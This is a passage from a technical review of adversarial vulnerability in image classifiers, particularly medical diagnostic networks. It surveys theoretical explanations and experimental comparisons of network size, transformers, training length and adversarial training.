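In this model, each image is a point in n-dimensional space. Healthy images come from a ball of radius 1 centred at −c on the first axis, and diseased images from a ball of radius 1 centred at +c. The classifier uses only the first coordinate, labelling an image "healthy" if that coordinate is negative and "disease" otherwise.

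When c is 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely, and in three dimensions this classifier would be wrong about 46% of the time. In 10,000 dimensions it is almost never wrong, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any hyperplane through its centre. The first coordinate of a random point typically differs from its ball's centre by only about 0.01, and the decision boundary is 0.05 from the centre, so very few points fall on the wrong side.

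Sutton and colleagues proved limits on how often each kind of failure or exception occurs. The table gives these limits for points spread evenly through the balls, where r is the Euclidean size of the change. The last column uses 10,000 dimensions, c = 0.05 and r = 0.1.

| Event | Upper limit on its probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier gets an unaltered point wrong | ½(1 − c²)^(n/2) | 1.8 in a million |
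| No change of size r makes the classifier wrong | ½(1 − (r − c)²)^(n/2) | 1.8 in a million |
| The classifier is wrong after a random change of size r | (1 − (c/(1 + r))²)^(n/2) | 3.2 in 100,000 |

An attacker moves the point 0.1 along the first axis, which takes it across a boundary typically 0.05 away. A random change of the same length spreads over all 10,000 directions and typically moves the point only about 0.001 along that axis. The attack is easy to compute because the gradient of the loss points exactly along the first axis.

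The model also produces universal perturbations like those Hirano and colleagues found. With the same n and c, any change that pushes one diseased point more than 0.1 past the boundary also pushes all but about 4 in a million of the other diseased points across it.

Random testing fails here because typical points lie some distance from the boundary. When Sutton and colleagues replaced the overlapping balls with two half-balls that touched, random changes caused a substantial share of errors in any number of dimensions. A wider gap is good for patients, but tests that use only noise can then miss the weakness.

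The 2024 journal version by Sutton and colleagues adds a result for any single image at distance h from a flat boundary. The chance that a random change of size up to r flips it is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{h^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

The team compared this explanation with real networks. They computed an attack on each image, then tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the attack. The last three columns show the share of vulnerable images for which at least one random change flipped the classification. The first three rows are medians over networks that each separated two classes.

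| Test images | Accuracy | Vulnerable to attack | Random, 2 times | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

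The general pattern matches the theory, since the ImageNet photographs, which have by far the most pixels, were the hardest to flip at random. But the numbers don't match closely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so for a random change ten times the size of the attack, the formula gives at most about one chance in 10 million per try, or one in 5,000 over 2,000 tries. The actual figure was 40.6%. Either the real boundaries curve around the images, or the attack, which searched in only one direction, overestimated the distance to the nearest boundary.

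The model makes several assumptions that scans may not meet, including that the points fill the balls fairly evenly. Chest X-rays, for example, all show ribs and lungs in similar places, so they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The 2023 version lets the density exceed that of an even spread by a factor of Aⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. With A = 1.01 and 10,000 dimensions, this factor is about 10⁴³ and the limits become meaningless. The 2024 version uses a fixed factor A instead. Sutton and colleagues also prove a more general version that allows any distribution of data and a gently curved boundary, but its limits depend on how often images fall close to the boundary, which someone would have to measure.

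The model also measures changes by their Euclidean size. Sutton and colleagues warn that under a fixed limit per pixel (epsilon), the Euclidean size of a change can grow with √n, so the result about random changes may not carry over to that case.

The two-ball model explains how high accuracy and resistance to noise can coexist with extreme vulnerability, but it doesn't explain why a network fails on an image that a doctor still reads correctly. The two centres are exactly 0.1 apart, so subtracting 0.1 from the first coordinate of every diseased point turns the diseased ball into the healthy one. The altered diseased images are then statistically identical to healthy images, and no classifier or doctor could tell them apart. But an attacked X-ray usually still looks diseased to a doctor, so the evidence of disease is still in the picture.

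### Problems on which accurate networks must be unstable

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, addressed that puzzle by proving that networks can be unstable even when a stable solution exists. Their theorem concerns certain classification problems and any fixed architecture, meaning a set number of layers with a set number of neurons in each. If there is enough data, the following holds with high probability:

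- Some network with that architecture classifies every training and validation point correctly.
- Every network with that architecture gives wrong answers after an arbitrarily small change to some of those points. A single change, affecting at most two input values, works on all the points in question.
- A network with different dimensions classifies all the points correctly and stays correct in a small region around each one.

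The classification problem in the proof is artificial. The correct label depends only on the first input value, and it alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes that narrow as that value approaches zero. The data points lie in successive stripes. The second value is zero for points with label 0 and a tiny positive number for points with label 1.

A small network can classify every point correctly by reading the label from the tiny second value and ignoring the stripes, but it fails if that value is erased. A network that ignored the second value would have to follow the stripes. The networks in the theorem use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output of a ReLU network of fixed size can bend only a limited number of times along a line. With enough stripes, a fixed-size network that relies on them must get some points wrong. A larger network can follow every stripe,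 so the network size needed for the stable solution grows with the amount of data.

In this proof, the unstable network succeeds by using a clue that is easy to learn but fragile. In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) conjecture that networks trained in the ordinary way on real images do the same, and call such clues "false structures". They imagine someone learning a foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures in which every fire truck comes with a small blue line. The learner may conclude that the word means "blue line", and would then score 100% on test pictures that also had the line but miss every fire truck without it. Thesing and colleagues say that mathematical proof alone cannot establish their conjecture, partly because real training only approximates the best solution. They also note that instability affects networks that reconstruct images,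 not just classifiers.

Bastounis and colleagues argue from their 2021 theorem that neither more data nor adversarial training can cure the instability as long as the architecture is fixed. This is true of the problems in the theorem, but the theorem shows only that such problems exist. There are uncountably many of them, but they could still be rare, since there are also uncountably many numbers between zero and one billionth. Nobody has shown that the boundary between images of healthy and collapsed lungs resembles the ever-narrower stripes in the theorem's problems.

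The theorem also needs an enormous amount of data. The number of training and validation points must exceed a constant times

$$\big[(N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}$$

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. For ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, a small network by current standards, this is about 10³⁰. Unless the constant, which the theorem does not specify, is minuscule, no collection of scans will ever be large enough for the theorem to apply to a network like ResNet-50. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an accurate diagnostic network must be unstable.

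A later theorem applies to networks with the same architecture. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) constructed problems that two such networks solve with zero loss on all the training and test data. One network is stable around every data point, while the other is unstable around nearly half of them. With 10,000 points, the probability that fewer than 4,500 are unstable is about 10⁻²². The largest difference between corresponding weights in the two networks can be arbitrarily small. Because both networks have zero loss, minimising the loss does not favour the stable one, even if training also keeps the weights small.

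The construction puts many of the data points exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary. As a simplified example, suppose each image is represented by a single score, which is exactly 1 for every diseased image and 0 for every healthy one. The rules "disease if the score is at least 1" and "disease if the score is at least 0.9" are then equally accurate, but under the first rule, the slightest decrease in a diseased image's score changes its classification to healthy.

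The training in this theorem also differs from ordinary medical training, because its loss depends only on the yes-or-no answer. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the probability that the network assigns to the correct diagnosis rises, so it rewards moving the boundary away from the training images. The near-identical weights are also less surprising than they sound. A network that ends by checking whether a number is positive or negative can often give the same answers with much smaller weights, and two sets of weights that are both close to zero are also close to each other.

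In the 2023 construction, a random change almost always flips the classification of an unstable point (with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ), so a simple noise test would reveal the problem. Diagnostic models, however, often withstand random noise of the same size as a computed pattern that makes them fail. This behavior is much closer to the two-ball model.

### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in experiments that everyday photographs contain clues like the tiny second value. They argued that many adversarial perturbations work by altering these clues.

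They define a feature as any function g that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero and its variance is 1. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

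A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition, but standard training rewards it all the same.

A made-up example shows how such a feature can dominate a diagnosis. Suppose a lesion's brightness averages 20 grey levels above some reference value in diseased patients and 20 below it in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 20. A measure of fine texture averages 0.5 above or below its own reference, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two measurements are independent and follow bell curves, brightness alone gives 84% accuracy, texture alone gives 98%, and the best combination gives 99%. That combination is

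$$\text{score} = 0.05 \times \text{brightness} + 8 \times \text{texture}$$

A typical diseased patient scores 0.05 × 20 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. Lowering the texture measure by one grey level reduces the score to −3 and flips the diagnosis, while lowering the brightness by one grey level changes the score by only 0.05. The model has learned the task correctly, but texture, its most informative measurement, is also the easiest to reverse. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this example, in which adversarial training reduces the influence of the fragile measurement by making the classifier treat it as noisier than it is.

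Their main experiment tested whether perturbations carry real information about the classes. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, and computed a small perturbation that made a standard network classify it as a cat. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

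| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the hardest test because every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "bird", so a network that learned from the visible animal would misclassify normal photographs. The new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports similar results for medical images.

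In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly robust, so fragility depends on the data as well as the training method.

Fragile features can also explain transfer attacks, since two networks trained on similar data will probably learn some of the same features. Researchers trained five network designs on relabelled images that had been perturbed using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images also tended to be fooled most often by perturbations computed on a ResNet-50.

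The explanation is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. Networks can't learn the task from these examples, and the perturbations don't transfer to other networks. They also cite Gabriel Goh, who found that in the version of their experiment with random labels, a small part of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the training images. The fixed-label version avoids this objection because its robust features point to the wrong class.

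### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In the example with brightness and texture, ignoring the fragile texture would lower the model's accuracy from 99% to 84%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a conflict between robustness and accuracy can be unavoidable, even with unlimited training data.

In one published toy example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. Many weak features each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η when the label is +1 or −η when it is −1. With η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label. But the average of 10,000 of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

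An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature's average from +0.03 to −0.03. The classifier that averages the weak features then gets only about 0.1% of cases right. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate under the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

No cleverer classifier can avoid the choice. If a classifier has an error rate of e on unaltered data and the strong feature is right with probability a, Tsipras and colleagues proved that

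$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{a}{1-a}\,e$$

If the strong feature matches the label in 95% of unaltered cases (a = 0.95), a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. In the other 5% of unaltered cases, the strong feature is wrong and following it is an error, so a classifier with only 1% errors overall can follow it in at most a fifth of them. The attack reverses all the weak features, which makes the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right look like the cases where it is wrong. The classifier then follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19% of all cases.

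*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this example does not produce proper adversarial examples. Once the attack shifts the weak features to favor the other class, the altered point may be more likely to belong to that class, so a classifier that changes its answer is responding correctly to the evidence. The same objection applies to the two-ball model. Whether the objection matters depends on whether the correct answer is defined by the patient's condition or by the evidence in the image. Altering the X-ray file of a patient with a collapsed lung does not change the patient's condition, so a changed diagnosis is still an error for that patient. But if the altered file contained no trace of the disease, it would be unfair to blame the model for missing it.

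*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" for image classification. If images of different classes are far enough apart, a classifier can be accurate and also give the same answer throughout a small region around each image. The paper's measurements on standard collections suggest that images from different classes are rarely, if ever, close enough to prevent this. The paper attributes the observed loss of accuracy to current training methods.

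Those measurements are good evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the particular images in a collection, but they can't exclude a conflict between accuracy and robustness on new images. Samples from Tsipras's toy example would look well separated too. With 10,000 features that each vary by about 1, any two cases almost certainly differ by several units in at least one feature, far more than the attacker's 0.06. The conflict still exists in that example because it concerns all the cases that could arise. According to the paper that reports the measurements, its results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution. Medical classes may also be less distinct than cats and trucks, since neighbouring grades of diabetic retinopathy blend into each other.

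Even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict, ordinary training may produce a fragile classifier. Ilyas and colleagues describe a set of distributions for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet training with any standard loss leads to one that is accurate but fragile. Only robust training produces the robust classifier. An accurate but fragile medical model therefore doesn't prove that its developers had to choose between accuracy and robustness.

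### Model size and smoothness

Ma and colleagues attribute much of the fragility of medical models to having too many weights. But Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model needs a very large number of weights to both fit noisy data and be smooth.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that the model's output can change per unit of Euclidean change in the input. A small L means that small changes have small effects. Suppose a model has p weights and learns from N images with n numbers each. If it fits the labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

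$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{Nn}{p}}$$

If a model has about one weight per training image, L must be at least about √n, which is large for images. Keeping L constant requires about Nn weights, or n times as many.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is therefore very unlikely to match a long list of random labels, and the chance that one fixed function fits all N labels is at most about e^(−Nn/L²). A family of M functions has M chances, so fitting becomes plausible only when log M reaches about Nn/L². For a model with p weights, log M is roughly p, and rearranging gives the law. Bubeck and Sellke also show that about Nn weights can be enough, by describing a function that stores every training point and places a smooth bump around each one.

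The law is hard to apply to scans because nobody knows their effective dimension. If each number in an image counts as a dimension, the public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, resized to 150,528 numbers each, would require about 17 billion weights. But pixels depend heavily on one another, and one estimate that Bubeck and Sellke cite puts the effective dimension of everyday photographs in ImageNet at about 40. With that value, the same X-rays would require about 4.5 million weights. ResNet-50 has about 25 million, so it could have more than enough or hundreds of times too few.

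Bubeck and Sellke make similar estimates, which they call highly speculative. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the law suggests that a robust network would need 1 million to 10 million weights, while robust networks in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues needed roughly 200,000 to 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion weights. The robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

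The law sets a minimum size for smooth fitting, but a network above that minimum can still be rough, so the law is consistent with the observation that a large medical network is brittle. It undermines the idea that shrinking a network will make it robust, at least when the smaller network still memorises noisy labels. Training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't avoid the law either, unless the large one is exponentially large. The law doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model starts to fit the noise, or if the network is too small to memorise the noise. This supports a narrower version of the "over-optimised" claim, in which the harm comes from fitting the training labels too closely rather than from having too many weights.

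A classifier with a small Lipschitz constant can still give unstable diagnoses. The two-ball classifier can be vulnerable even when its score has a gentle slope, because typical points lie close to its boundary. Dividing all of a model's scores by 1,000 also makes L 1,000 times smaller without changing any diagnosis. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces L with the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer, and proves a similar law for this distance. Under its assumptions, a classifier that fits noisy data with about as many weights as training images must have a small average distance to the boundary, and a large average distance again requires about Nn weights. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, wider networks were more stable.

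*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the original law's assumption of isoperimetry, which requires smooth functions to be nearly constant over the data. According to *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026), one of Wu, Huang and Zhang's results is that L must be at least about √(N/p) for arbitrary bounded data, without the factor n. The argument for needing n times as many weights is therefore much weaker if scans do not satisfy isoperimetry.

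Peter's theorems keep the factor n under looser conditions. They cover data with more extreme values than the original law allowed, mixtures of different kinds of image, and training examples that depend on earlier ones. They also cover models with several outputs, such as a list of diagnoses.

Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the weights stay within a reasonable size, and they showed that three-layer networks can violate the law if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer networks with weights of any size if they use ReLU or a similar function made of straight pieces. Such a network needs about one neuron per training example, up to a logarithmic factor, to fit noisy labels smoothly.

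Size alone does not make a network robust. Peter cites a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues of two simplified kinds of network. One kind, whose first layer stays at its random starting values, remained sensitive to small changes however many weights it had. The other became robust once it had about Nn weights, as the law would suggest.

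## Experiments on what makes a model more or less brittle

The theorems leave open whether a real diagnostic network becomes more brittle as developers enlarge it, train it longer or improve its accuracy. Experiments can test each factor by changing it and keeping the rest the same. Few published comparisons do this cleanly, and those on network size have conflicting results.

### Network size

Paschali and colleagues compared three classifiers on 1,300 skin photographs in ten classes. Two were Inception networks with more than 100 layers each, and the third was MobileNet, a much more compact design. They also compared three networks that outlined structures in brain MRI scans. They tested the networks with transfer attacks and, as a control, with random noise that left the images as similar to the originals (by SSIM) as the attacks did. The table gives accuracy for the skin networks and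 overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1, for the brain networks.

| Network | Unaltered | Random noise | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 (skin) | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| InceptionV4 (skin) | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| MobileNet (skin) | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% |
| SegNet (brain) | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net (brain) | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet (brain) | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

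InceptionV4 and MobileNet were almost equally accurate on unaltered photographs, but the attacks lowered MobileNet's accuracy by 23.6 percentage points and InceptionV4's by only 17.7. Paschali and colleagues conclude that depth seems to make a classifier more resistant, which is the opposite of what Ma and colleagues' overparameterisation theory would predict. But random noise also lowered MobileNet's accuracy by 15 points and InceptionV4's by only 5, so MobileNet may simply have been more sensitive to changes of every kind.

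The brain comparison is better controlled, because the team kept the networks' complexity similar and varied the skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers. U-Net and DenseNet did equally well on unaltered scans, but DenseNet kept far more of its performance under attack. So the way a network's layers are connected can greatly affect how brittle it is, even among networks of similar complexity. But the dataset had only 27 brain scans, and the team tested on about a fifth of them.

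Four years later, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion about depth. They tested four ResNets, with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and CBR-LargeT, a plain network with five convolutional layers. They trained each network ten times from random starting weights. All five scored between 95% and 97.5% on unaltered images. The table gives their accuracy under a full-access PGD attack.

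| Network | Chest X-ray | Skin | Retinal scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT (5 layers) | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues advise medical users who can't properly defend a model against attacks to pick the smallest one that performs adequately. The gaps in the table are the widest they found, because for each task they chose the attack size that separated the networks most. They give those sizes as 1, 0.1 and 2 without a unit. If the unit is one grey level, the skin attack changed each pixel by a tenth of a level, which an ordinary image file can't store.

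A more serious problem is that "smallest" here means the fewest layers. CBR-LargeT has about 8.5 million weights, because its filters are 7 by 7 pixels and their number doubles with each layer, from 32 to 512. An 8-layer ResNet of the usual slim design has fewer than 100,000 weights. The most robust network in the study may therefore have had far more weights than the runner-up. Its large filters or lack of skip connections could explain its robustness just as well as its small number of layers.

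The four ResNets are a fairer test, since they belong to one family. The 8-layer version was the most robust on all three tasks, but there was no consistent trend between 20 and 50 layers on skin or retinal images. The ranking also changed after adversarial training. ResNet-8 was then the most robust on X-rays, with 82.1% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 61.1% for ResNet-50. On retinal scans, ResNet-50 was the most robust, with 68.0% compared with 47.3% for ResNet-8.

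These experiments only weakly support reading "over-optimised" as "overparameterised". Very shallow networks did better in one study, and Xu and colleagues found that robustness fell with depth in three ResNets, but none of the experiments varied the number of weights while keeping the design fixed.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, whereas a vision transformer works with patches. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared the two on microscope slides. The main task was telling apart three types of kidney cancer. They trained the models on 897 patients from a public archive and tested them on 249 patients from Aachen, so the test also covered a change of hospital. The table gives the AUC under PGD attacks of increasing size.

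| Epsilon | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

On a second task, telling apart two types of stomach cancer, the largest of these attacks lowered the ResNet's AUC from 0.782 to zero. The transformer was again significantly more robust.

To check whether the transformer's advantage came from its size or from its larger pre-training collection, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues added a third network, BiT, a ResNet with more weights and more pre-training. At an epsilon of 0.0015, PGD succeeded on 50.2% of image tiles with the ResNet, 45.6% with BiT and 14.4% with the transformer. AutoAttack succeeded on 48.7%, 56.9% and 13.3%, respectively. The team describes BiT as even more vulnerable than the ResNet, but at this epsilon only AutoAttack succeeded more often on BiT. The transformer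 was robust to both attacks despite its large number of weights, which counts against blaming brittleness on the number of weights alone. The team also found that the transformer's gradients were smaller and that it kept the types of cancer further apart in its internal representation.

These attacks were all extremely small. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.0015 is less than half a grey level. When the team raised epsilon to 0.1, about 25 grey levels, AutoAttack succeeded on 54.9% of tiles with the ResNet and 55.8% with the transformer, so the earlier advantage had disappeared.

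Later work has tested transformers between those two extremes. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested two transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny, and a convolutional network, MobileNetV3, on detecting malaria parasites in a collection of 27,558 blood cell images. A 20-step PGD attack at an epsilon of 0.03, twenty times the largest in the table above, reduced all three models to 0% accuracy.

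A weaker, one-step attack had suggested otherwise. Hasan and colleagues had compressed Swin-Tiny for use on phones by storing many of its weights as 8-bit integers. Under this attack, the compressed version kept 68% accuracy, while the uncompressed one fell to 15%. They attribute this to gradient masking, in which irregularities in the loss surface make a single measurement of its slope misleading. The repeated attack didn't have this problem. Under everyday changes, Swin-Tiny was slightly more accurate than MobileNetV3, scoring 98.2% against 95.9% on the most heavily blurred images.

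The seven pathology foundation models that Wang, Yang and colleagues disrupted with a single pattern were also vision transformers, but that pattern could change pixels by 20 grey levels. A transformer may need a larger perturbation than a convolutional network, but it can still fail completely when the perturbation is less than eight grey levels.

### Training length

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely hurts accuracy on new images, even after the network has memorised its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy on new images. They tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout training on house numbers (SVHN) and three collections of everyday photographs.

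| Images | Epsilon | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The loss on attacked training images kept falling while accuracy on attacked test images got worse, so the networks were fitting the particular images they had trained on. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The simplest remedy was early stopping, which means holding back some images, measuring robust accuracy on them during training, and keeping the version of the network that scores best. With 1,000 images held back from CIFAR-10, this came within 0.2 points of the best result possible in hindsight. Penalising large weights or blanking out parts of the training images did no better. Only adding extra images labelled by another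 network clearly improved on early stopping.

Wider networks overfitted too, but their best robust accuracy was higher. More training and more weights both help a network fit the data more closely, yet here they had opposite effects on robustness. This supports interpreting "over-optimised" as overfitted rather than overparameterised.

Two later papers investigate the cause of robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to networks memorising labels that assign all the probability to one class. This resembles the harm from fitting noisy labels that Bubeck and Sellke's theorem describes. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports that robust overfitting is a major problem when training uses a strong attack, but not when it uses a weak one.

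These findings concern adversarially trained networks, and most diagnostic models are not trained that way. An ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy near zero at these perturbation sizes, so longer training can't lower it much further. To find out whether ordinary models grow more brittle as training continues, someone would have to measure the smallest perturbation that changes the model's diagnosis of each image at successive stages. Nobody seems to have published a medical replication of the Rice experiment either, although *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* describes medical models whose developers stopped adversarial training early, as Rice and colleagues recommend.

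The same paper has good evidence that ordinary brittleness doesn't come from overfitting. If a network were fragile because it had memorised quirks of its training images, the fragile patterns would be useless on new images. Using Ilyas and colleagues' method, the researchers trained networks on images in which only the fragile patterns matched the labels, then tested them on unaltered images. The networks reached 59.2% accuracy on nine types of bowel tissue, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Because the new labels were random, some robust features may also have helped predict them, as Goh found with photographs, but probably not enough to explain accuracy this far above chance.

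These findings are compatible. A network can be brittle without overfitting if it learns fragile patterns that hold for new patients. If developers then train it to resist attacks, it can overfit to the attacked images and lose some of the robustness it gained.

### Adversarial training on CT, mammography and MRI

Adversarial training is the cleanest of these experiments, because developers can keep the network and the patients the same and change only the objective. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, tried it on three cancer tasks. Each model had to decide whether a lesion was malignant. All three were VGG16 networks pre-trained on other images, and the team trained them on two-thirds of the lesions and tested them on the rest. For adversarial training, half of the images in every batch were PGD-attacked versions.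 The study's 2021 preprint gives these results:

| | CT (lung nodules) | Mammography (breast lesions) | MRI (brain lesions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lesions | 2,600 | 1,696 | 4,000 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Largest fall under attack | 49.8 points | 52.9 points | 87.3 points |
| Lowest accuracy under attack | 25.6% | 23.5% | 6.3% |
| Largest gain from adversarial training | 42.9 points | 35.7 points | 73.2 points |

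The gains in the last row are for attacked images, at the attack size that showed the most improvement. Adding them to the row above shows that the retrained models scored at least 68.5% for CT, 59.2% for mammography and 79.5% for MRI at that size. The classes were balanced, so guessing would score 50%, and the mammography model may still have been only a little better than that. Retraining helped less against larger attacks. Models trained on perturbations that were too large failed to learn and did badly on unaltered images as well.

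Joel and colleagues also attacked the same type of network on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs. At an epsilon of 0.004, accuracy was still 99.0% on digits and 71.9% on photographs, but only 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. They conclude that medical models are more vulnerable. Image size may explain part of the gap, since the digits and photographs are at most 32 pixels across, and a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change.

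Images near a model's decision boundary are easier to attack, and the model is also more likely to misclassify them without an attack. When Joel and colleagues removed the 20% of test images whose classifications were easiest to flip, the original models' accuracy on the rest rose by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. They suggest sending easily flipped images to a radiologist.

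### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat worse on unaltered images. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) calls the drop mild, but measurements vary widely. The last two rows of the table use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class so that common diagnoses don't dominate the score.

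| Task and network | Epsilon in training | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer type, ResNet-50 | 0.0015 | AUC 0.960 | AUC 0.954 |
| Pneumonia on X-ray, ResNet-8 | 3/255 | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| Pneumonia on X-ray, ResNet-32 | 3/255 | 97.4% | 84.9% |
| Melanoma, ResNet-8 | 1/255 | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Retinal disease, wide ResNet | 4/255 | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Bowel tissue type, wide ResNet | 4/255 | 88.6% | 76.1% |

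The first row is from Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, the next three are from Rodriguez and colleagues, and the last two are from *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, which reports a performance drop of 2 to 12 points across five collections. The kidney model's performance dropped very little, but it was trained against a far smaller perturbation than the others. Even so, the training raised its AUC under the largest of the main attacks from 0.429 to 0.932.

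*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes a much larger comparison for everyday photographs. It compares the published accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from a public ranking with that of the same designs after ordinary training. Where an exact match existed, the adversarially trained models were on average 4.0 to 14.0 points less accurate, depending on the images and the type of attack. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. Because the comparison relies on published figures, differences in training data and methods also affect the gaps. The loss of accuracy has been shrinking. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, about six points below the best ordinary model of any design.

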